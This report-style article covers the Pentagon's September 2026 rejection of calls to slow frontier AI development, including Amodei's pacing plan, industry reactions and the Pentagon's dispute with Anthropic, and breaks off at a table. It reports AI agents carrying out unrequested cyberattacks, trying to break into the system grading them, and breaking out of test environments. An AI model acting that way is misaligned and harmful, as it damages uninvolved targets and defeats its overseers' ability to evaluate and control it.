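# The Pentagon's rejection of calls to slow AI development, September 2026

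## The officials, their offices and the events of September 2026

In September 2026 three senior officials of the US Department of Defense publicly rejected calls to slow the development of artificial intelligence. The calls began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, warned on the social network X that AI companies were gambling with human lives. Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of such fears, according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg report. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed what AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) calls a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of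 SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, spoke of a race that the country cannot lose. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

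The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and "the Pentagon" is the everyday name for the same body.

### Slowdown, pause and adoption

A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A pause is a slowdown to a complete but temporary stop. Both were under discussion in September. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed only a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Companies also use the word "pause" for smaller steps that do not stop AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, said they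 were pausing some evaluations, which are tests of what a model can and will do, after their models broke out of test environments in the summer.

A slowdown can be unilateral or coordinated. In a unilateral slowdown, one company or country reduces its pace and its rivals do not. In a coordinated slowdown, each side reduces its pace on condition that the others do the same, so each needs a way to check that the others are complying, which arms-control negotiators call verification. A plan can also be both. If every American laboratory slowed down together and no Chinese laboratory did, the slowdown would be coordinated among the American companies but unilateral for the United States. Stanley's phrase, "unilateral disarmament", means giving up a weapon or an advantage while an adversary keeps its own, so it applies only to a plan in which the United States slows down alone.

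Developing frontier AI also differs from adopting it. A company develops a frontier model by spending months of computing time and research on a system more capable than the last, whereas an organisation adopts one by giving its staff an existing model. The Pentagon's main example of adoption is GenAI.mil, which the Department of War describes as its official enterprise AI platform and which gives staff access to commercial models. Users rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to about 1.5 million in June 2026, according to figures from Michael reported by DefenseScoop (2026). This growth did not require anyone to invent a better model. Michael attributed it to clarifying where staff could find the tools and what the rules allowed, and to launching Google's Gemini on the department's unclassified networks.

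The armed forces could therefore keep adopting AI at full speed while the laboratories slowed down. The slowdown would still affect them eventually, because the models they hoped to adopt in a year or two would arrive later. Much of the September argument is about how much harm that delay would do, which depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

In his post, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Self-improving AI does the research needed to build more capable AI, so each advance can help produce the next. It is entirely a matter of developing AI, and a soldier who uses a chatbot to summarise documents contributes to it only through the fees paid for the service.

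### The three officials

Emil Michael is the under secretary of defense for research and engineering (The Next Web, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) and acts as the department's chief technology officer. He was once a senior executive at Uber. He has led the Pentagon's effort to speed up AI adoption across the armed forces, and he helped lead its talks with Anthropic about safeguards on military use of the company's models. Those talks broke down early in 2026, and the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security.

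Michael's office can also waive some of the rules that slow the military's adoption of AI. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented his AI plans at SpaceX's Texas headquarters in January 2026, he said he had set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" inside the research and engineering office. According to the department's own account, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the team may waive any requirement not set by statute and may take other obstacles to the deputy secretary. The barriers Hegseth listed were limits on data sharing, the security approvals software needs before it may run on military networks, testing and evaluation, and contracting. Removing them gets finished models to military users sooner but does not affect how quickly AI companies train new ones.

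In the same speech, Hegseth named Cameron Stanley head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, which is also the abbreviation for Stanley's title). Stanley is an Air Force veteran who has spent most of his career in or near the department. The fullest account of his career comes from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of officials' ties to industry. Stanley ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI warfare programme, from 2021 to 2022. He was then chief data officer to the under secretary for intelligence, where he helped build a platform for developing language models for intelligence work. From April 2024 to January 2026 he worked for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, helping US intelligence agencies move to its cloud. Amazon Web Services is now one of the suppliers on GenAI.mil, which Stanley oversees.

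GenAI.mil is one of seven priority projects that Stanley supervises. The others cover new ways of fighting with AI, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for managing battles, simulation, the quick conversion of intelligence into weapons, tools for deterrence, and agents for office work. Since March 2026 his office has also overseen the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines AI models with military data to speed up the work from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define "deployment velocity metrics" for the priority projects and told it to report on them at least monthly. Stanley's office therefore builds AI agents and applications, and Hegseth measures it by how fast it gets them into use. None of the seven projects is meant to train a more capable general-purpose model.

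Troy Meink is the civilian head of the Department of the Air Force, which contains both the Air Force and the Space Force. A service secretary recruits, trains and equips forces, and combatant commanders direct them in operations. Before taking the post in 2025, Meink was the second-ranking official at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that builds and runs American spy satellites. He has authority over what AI his two services buy and how they prepare to use it, but he must follow Hegseth's department-wide orders. One order required every service secretary to send the CDAO a catalogue of the service's data within 30 days, so that the department could make the data available to AI.

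### Who could decide the pace of development

None of the three could order Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to develop its next model more slowly, or forbid it to do so. Their formal powers cover military adoption of AI, across the whole department for Michael and Stanley and in two of the armed services for Meink. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in an AP report, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, that the companies could in theory slow down at any time. Competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump held them back. Congress could impose a pace by law, and an agreement with China would be a matter for the president.

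As a large customer, the Pentagon can still influence the pace of AI development by rewarding or dropping suppliers. Michael said on 10 September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, which gives that business to other developers.

Officials applied more direct pressure in a lawsuit over electricity. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI, Musk's AI company, over gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis and that, the suit alleges, run without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. The US government asked to join the case and have the court dismiss it, and Stanley supplied a supporting declaration, according to the Revolving Door Project. He called xAI's model Grok one of four frontier models "currently capable of supporting national security applications", and argued that any limit on the data centre's energy would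 impair the department's ability to carry out its mission. The decision lies with a judge, but an official whose job is adoption was arguing in court for the power supply of a company that develops frontier AI. Hegseth's plan to put data centres on military land, partly with private money, would also help developers, since computing power is what they need most.

These levers can speed up development somewhat or shift it from one company to another, but they give the Pentagon no authority to grant or refuse a slowdown. The three officials' statements in September were arguments against slowing down, made on behalf of a large customer that had the president's support.

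### Dates from 8 to 29 September

AP dates Coxon's post to Tuesday, 8 September, while the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, in a report by 杨, *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*, dates it to Wednesday. Both are correct, because the post went up shortly after 8 p.m. on Tuesday in Washington, when it was already Wednesday morning in Beijing. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) links to the post, and the link contains the post's number, which X bases partly on the time of posting. That number corresponds to 00:04 Universal Time on 9 September. The dates below are in Washington time.

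Xi Jinping's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September, the dates given in the caption in Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump welcomes Xi to Washington with lavish praise*. Some accounts mention only the 24th, the day of the White House talks. Xinhua's *Xi lands in U.S. for state visit, greeted by Trump at airport* (2026) is dated 24 September because it appeared on Thursday morning in China, but it reports that he landed on Wednesday afternoon, the 23rd. Stanley made his remark on 23 September or earlier, since Graham's report is time-stamped 2 a.m. Universal Time on the 24th, when it was still the evening of the 23rd in Washington.

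- Tuesday 8 September: Coxon announces his resignation on X and warns that AI companies are racing towards self-improving AI.
- Wednesday 9 September: Sanders agrees with Coxon on social media, having promised a bill to pause AI development.
- Thursday 10 September: Michael answers Coxon's post at the conference in Washington.
- Saturday 12 September: Amodei and Altman call for a slowdown, as Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports; by the end of the day the four biggest laboratories have endorsed one.
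- Sunday 13 September: AFP's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026) brings the first response from the leadership of Congress.
- Monday 14 September: China's foreign ministry dismisses Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).
- Tuesday 22 September: Trump speaks to the United Nations General Assembly, the occasion of AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).
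- Wednesday 23 September: Xi lands at Joint Base Andrews, outside Washington; Stanley makes his "unilateral disarmament" remark by that evening.
- Thursday 24 September: Trump and Xi hold talks in the Oval Office, followed by a state banquet to which the White House has invited the heads of major AI companies.
- Friday 25 September: Xi's visit ends with tea at the White House and a tour of the National Archives, on the schedule in *Xi Jinping arrives in US to personal Trump welcome* (2026).
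- Tuesday 29 September: Trump and six AI companies sign the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Michael used the phrase "doom loop" in response to one researcher's warning, two days before Amodei published his essay. No head of a leading laboratory had yet proposed September's plan for a coordinated slowdown. That plan had been public for eleven days when Stanley's remark was reported.

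## What the researchers and company heads asked for

On 10 September, Michael answered a warning that Jacob Coxon had made in seven posts on X. Coxon was 27 and had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Pretraining research makes models more capable. Coxon did not work on alignment research, which tries to make a model's actions match what people intend.

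### Coxon's posts

Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly". In a post that Constantin summarises, he warned that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology may wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. In another, which the blogger paddo quotes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but admit their fear in private. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first.

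Coxon wrote less about what to do. He wrote that the last stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning that a few employees on an office messaging service should not make that decision for everyone. He also wrote that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", so he raised a pause in development only as something that might be needed. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do. That is a little harsh, since he did mention a ban, but Michael was certainly not responding to a worked-out policy.

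Coxon's first post mentions three years of research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", but he spent most of that time at OpenAI. He told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for roughly four months and had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from talking up the company's value. The Daily Caller, which paddo cites, says he joined in July 2026, at most ten weeks before he resigned, and some critics say he stayed only six weeks. By any of these figures, he had seen little of Anthropic from the inside, and his account of the company needed support from people who knew it better.

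The posts spread much further than earlier warnings of the same kind. Bloomberg counted more than 150 million views of the first post by 10 September, and paddo found 169 million three days later. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a complaint that safety had lost out to products, the announcement drew about 6 million views. One person can account for several views in these figures. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the posts appeared, which paddo takes as a sign of an arranged press release. This coverage explains some of the early attention.

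### The researchers' replies

Support came from people still employed at the two companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He gave his personal estimate of the chance as more than 10 percent within the next decade. The figure is Hubinger's, though some press reports have attributed it to Coxon. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* also credits it to an Anthropic safety specialist other than Coxon. Coxon's "end of the decade" comes around 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan that was "clearly on track".

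Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. Marks and a colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to a Fortune report that paddo cites. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment "calls for extreme caution", and two members of the company's safety staff said, speaking for themselves, that the laboratories should slow down. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

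These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what insiders believe, because the insiders confirmed it. They are weaker evidence that the belief is true. Researchers who work with the newest models may well see dangers that outsiders miss, but a short post stating a probability gives outsiders no evidence to check.

Much of the criticism concerned Coxon's record or the proposed remedy rather than the danger itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unregulated race between a few companies was likely to produce the worst outcomes. He objected to letting those companies regulate themselves when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely and said that controlling an AI smarter than all of humanity would be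 an immense challenge. But he argued that Anthropic adds to the risk by treating its model Claude as if it were a person. A remark also circulated in which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, supposedly called Coxon's posts "outlandish", but paddo could find no original source for it.

### Amodei's plan

Two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, they wanted the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. By mid-September the letter had almost 1,400 signatures. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) quotes its request for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development later, which is a more modest request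 than an immediate slowdown.

Dario Amodei took up the letter's phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had thought a slowdown basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. On 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

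Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

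Under Amodei's proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his view, "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when others proposed a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

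The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei names METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example. In her survey of the industry's positions, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), AP's Kaitlyn Huamani describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, the United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and compliance can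 be verified.

On 12 September, Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow AI development. Evaluators with laptops and badges can report publicly whether a company is keeping a promise about its pace, which is why Amodei calls them the key to verification, but no such promise existed that day. Puel believed this was the first time a laboratory had committed to unilateral measures of this kind, and called them modest.

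Development would start to slow only at the second step, which needs other people's consent. Competitors who agree to limit their progress may be breaking antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would require government support. The companies would also have to settle the terms, which Leicht says could cover thresholds for what models can do, the share of computing power that goes into research, or the division of staff and money between running today's models and developing new ones. Leicht thinks that if a single major developer stayed out of the agreement, almost as much risk would remain as before.

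### The condition about China

Amodei also said the democracies could slow down by themselves, but by no more than the lead that American companies hold over Chinese ones. "If we slow down by more than this amount", he writes in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security. If American companies were eight months ahead, for example, they could slow down by less than eight months in total, and any further delay would require China to slow down too.

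If the lead is shorter than a year, the second step cannot provide the hoped-for extra year or two, and the rest has to come from an agreement with Beijing or from making the lead longer. Amodei wants both. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged the US government to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

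The two aims work against each other. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected in an interview with the state-run Global Times that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while proposing restrictions to slow China down. That description is accurate. The Chinese government has little reason to join a slowdown whose terms keep it behind, although it might find other reasons to join. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

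Amodei's published plan already accounted for the Pentagon's main objection, that a rival might catch up, and limited what the United States should do based on that risk.

### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Elon Musk was the first to respond, about an hour after the essay appeared. He had stayed out of the industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown. His full endorsement was "Dario is right," with no pace or conditions specified. In an interview with The Economist that summer, he had proposed that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two and point out problems. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release, and thought that rivals had an incentive to keep each other honest. Such a review would delay the release of a finished model but would not necessarily slow work on the next one.

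Sam Altman wrote at 12.30 p.m. that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development. He had just told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. He described a slowdown as a by-product of that work. Progress would remain rapid, he wrote, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. He also said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In the comments Huamani reports, he did not make this caution conditional on what rivals or China did.

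OpenAI as a company had gone a little further a few days before Amodei's essay. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that it would support mandatory national safety requirements, work with other frontier laboratories with or without the government, and promote compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Like Anthropic, OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access.

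Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was the last to write, at 7 p.m., and the most guarded. He wrote that "the details need working through" but that the direction was correct. He did not say how long the slowdown should last either. Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. The body would write test procedures and examine models in areas that matter to national security, probably with industry funding.

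On 12 September only Amodei had set out a plan for slowing down, and the other three endorsed it in a sentence or two each. That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know the talk was a bid to capture regulators or "an election-season psyop".

### Zuckerberg's refusal

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta would not join the calls to slow down. He argued that each company should make sure its own technology is safe and already has good reason to, since it faces "significant liability" for any harm. He wrote on X that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive "to move at the pace required to train its models safely". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the other companies, similarly argued that market forces were enough and that the industry needed no new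 laws.

Zuckerberg rejected coordination, but his statement leaves room for Meta to slow down if it found that safe training required it. He and Amodei disagree about whether a company will choose the safe pace on its own. Amodei thinks commercial competition pushes companies to cut corners, because a company that takes more time risks losing customers to a faster one. Liability counters that pressure, but courts can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes that Coxon and Hubinger had in mind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of Anthropic, calls liability vital but insufficient on its own. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for ordinary failures, where the injured can sue and the company can pay.

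Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but did not want a handful of laboratories to control the process.

### Companies that stopped alone

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, according to an Axios article on the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. It began a broader pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That pause was still in effect when the press reported Stanley's remark about unilateral disarmament.

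No rival had to stop in return. The August and September pauses were also short, and the second had a specific internal cause. They show that a frontier developer can interrupt its most important work for a week or two and stay competitive, but they are poor evidence about a year-long slowdown, in which the lost time would add up and customers would have reason to leave.

Anthropic had been sceptical of pausing alone. The company had said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as Amodei's essay, quotes the statement at second hand. By the end of November, Anthropic had nevertheless acted alone, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained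 model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is aimed directly at self-improving AI, but Parekh (2026) points out in the newsletter post *AI* that it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei (2026) announced these measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he repeats that a full stop would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI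 first.

### Unilateral and coordinated proposals

The table sorts the proposals and the companies' own measures by how they would affect the pace of development and who else would have to act.

| Proposal or measure | Effect on the pace of development | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: possible temporary ban on improving capabilities | A pause | Whoever imposes the ban; unilateral for the United States if only American law applies |
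| Amodei, step 1: embedded evaluators | None directly | Nobody; unilateral |
| Amodei, step 2: limits among companies in democracies | Slower, by no more than the lead over China | Rival companies and governments; coordinated among companies, but China does not slow down |
| Amodei, step 3: agreement with authoritarian governments | Slower on all sides | China and others, with verification; coordinated |
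| Altman: time for monitoring and safety cases | Somewhat slower | Nobody for OpenAI's own work; OpenAI also seeks common rules |
| Musk: rivals review each new model | A week or two before release | Competitors; coordinated |
| Hassabis: standards body | Depends on its tests | The industry; coordinated |
| Zuckerberg: each company sets its own safe pace | Whatever the company decides | Nobody; unilateral |
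| OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay | A temporary stop or delay at one company | Nobody; unilateral |

The unilateral measures were mostly small, and the larger slowdowns depended on other companies or on China. Amodei's second step comes closest to fitting Stanley's phrase, but its ceiling is meant to keep the United States from giving up its lead. Coxon's ban could go further, but his posts did not specify its terms.

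None of these proposals asked the military to stop using AI. They would only have delayed the delivery of new models to the Pentagon, by a week or two under Musk's scheme and by no more than the length of the lead over China under Amodei's second step.

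## Emil Michael's answer and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Emil Michael answered Coxon on Thursday 10 September, at a defence industry conference in Washington. "It's easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop", he said, citing predictions that AI will put 40% of Americans out of work and that it will destroy humanity. He attributed these predictions to "fear of data centers, fear of change", and said all the fears had come together in "one well-written tweet". According to Claims Journal, he also suggested that the free market, collaboration across the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms. The article paraphrased these remarks and did not explain how he thought the three remedies would work.

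Michael does not mention a slowdown in the remarks quoted by Bloomberg or in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). He was responding to a warning, and Amodei had not yet published his plan. Michael thought the fears were exaggerated and the remaining harms manageable, so he presumably saw no need to slow down, but he did not argue against any particular proposal.

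### Fear as an explanation

Michael may be partly right about why the posts spread. Many Americans dislike data centres and worry about their jobs, and a well-written post can reach people who were already uneasy. The number of views doesn't measure how dangerous AI is.

The reason people believe something doesn't determine whether it is true. None of Michael's reported remarks address the danger itself, which he would have had to do to show that Coxon was wrong. He could have argued, for instance, that AI is nowhere near doing its own research, or that developers can reliably detect and correct a model that pursues the wrong goals.

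His explanation also fits the public better than it fits the researchers. Evan Hubinger and Jakub Pachocki, who supported Coxon or urged extreme caution, work for companies that are building data centres as fast as they can, and their careers depend on rapid change. Their concern is unlikely to come from fear of data centres or rapid change.

Michael's two examples, jobs and an AI that escapes human control, also need separate answers. Economists can check a jobs forecast against employment figures, but even if the forecast turned out to be completely wrong, an AI escaping human control would be no less likely.

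### The three remedies

Market forces, on which Zuckerberg and Huang also relied, work for ordinary failures that customers can see, trace to the product and recover from.

They work much less well for a catastrophe, because the company bears only part of the cost. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent expected damage of five times its cost. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the possible damage exceeds the company's value.

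If companies across the industry collaborated, one that discovered a dangerous behaviour in its own model could warn the others before they trained the same behaviour into theirs. A safety standard that every company followed would also put none of them at a disadvantage. Collaboration would be weaker if a company stayed out, as Meta did in September, or signed up and then skimped on safety where nobody could check. Amodei's second step, common limits among companies in democracies, is a form of industry collaboration, so Michael's second remedy could include a coordinated slowdown if the companies took it that far.

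Working with the government gives companies knowledge they cannot get on their own. For example, officials can test whether a model can break into classified networks while keeping the design of those networks secret from the company. In August the administration told the largest developers that it would review new models for such dangers and for help with biological weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprint from the New York Times. The review exempts open models, which users can customise. Many of these come from China. An executive who had heard the details told the newspaper that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

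Government review can also fail because the Pentagon wants new models quickly, and an official whose job is to speed up adoption may be reluctant to hear that a model needs three more months of work. All three remedies are useful against ordinary accidents, but each would need something Michael did not mention to work against the outcome Coxon described, such as liability that the company could pay, a way to bind companies that refuse to join, or a reviewer with the power to delay a release.

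### A better case for scepticism

A stronger argument for Michael's position than the one he gave is that AI researchers have raised alarms before that came to little. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years, but hospitals were still training them ten years later.

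An official who remembers such cases has good reason to ask for more than a researcher's word. Researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction are also weak evidence. Hubinger could not calculate his figure of more than 10 percent from past cases, because there are none. People who fear AI are also more likely to go into AI safety, so agreement within a safety team is weaker evidence than it seems.

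Other informed people give much lower figures. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects put it at 0.38%. Long discussions between the two groups did little to narrow the gap.

These are reasons to distrust the exact number, but they are equally reasons to doubt anyone who is sure the risk is close to zero. Even at 0.38%, the expected loss would be about 30 million lives. The record of false alarms is also limited as evidence. Some disasters didn't happen because people heeded the warning, as programmers did before the year 2000, and no one would survive to record a correct warning of extinction. GPT-2 could barely stay coherent for a page, whereas the agents in the OpenAI incident that worried Amodei carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked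 for.

Someone can doubt that AI will cause extinction without being confident in military AI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, also calls the technology industry's doomsday scenarios imaginary, but thinks they distract from a real one involving AI and two nuclear powers.

### Two limits on military use

When Michael spoke, the Pentagon had been at odds with Anthropic for almost a year. They had started on good terms. Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given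 Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Pentagon officials told the New York Times that Anthropic had given them 25 pages of restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human intervention. The Pentagon could already use Claude for other military purposes, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

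Amodei explained the two limits in emails to Michael between December and March. On weapons, he said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic was concerned that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that lawmakers had not foreseen. Amodei thought the law allowed too much, so a promise to obey it would not have resolved this concern.

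Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or use autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. The department objected to a supplier setting the terms. Parnell wrote that it would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026). Hegseth told Amodei that Raytheon does not decide how the military uses the missiles Raytheon makes.

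Michael's position has a serious argument behind it. Elected officials, unlike companies, answer to voters for military decisions, and a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier's permission. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If exceptions would have worked that way, he had reason to object.

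A missile maker like Raytheon does tell its customer when a missile can't be trusted to hit the right target, and Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was largely a warning of that kind. Its limit on surveillance was mainly a judgement about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens. The Pentagon's argument about democratic authority is strongest on surveillance, but that is also where citizens have most reason to want a check on the government.

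### Two designations under two laws

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel a company to supply the government. Invoking the act would imply that the company was essential to national security, although the department was also threatening to label it a danger. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

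Michael afterwards wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March setting out the risk, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Both define a supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage and malicious interference with government systems, but the older law requires the risk to come from an adversary.

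| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
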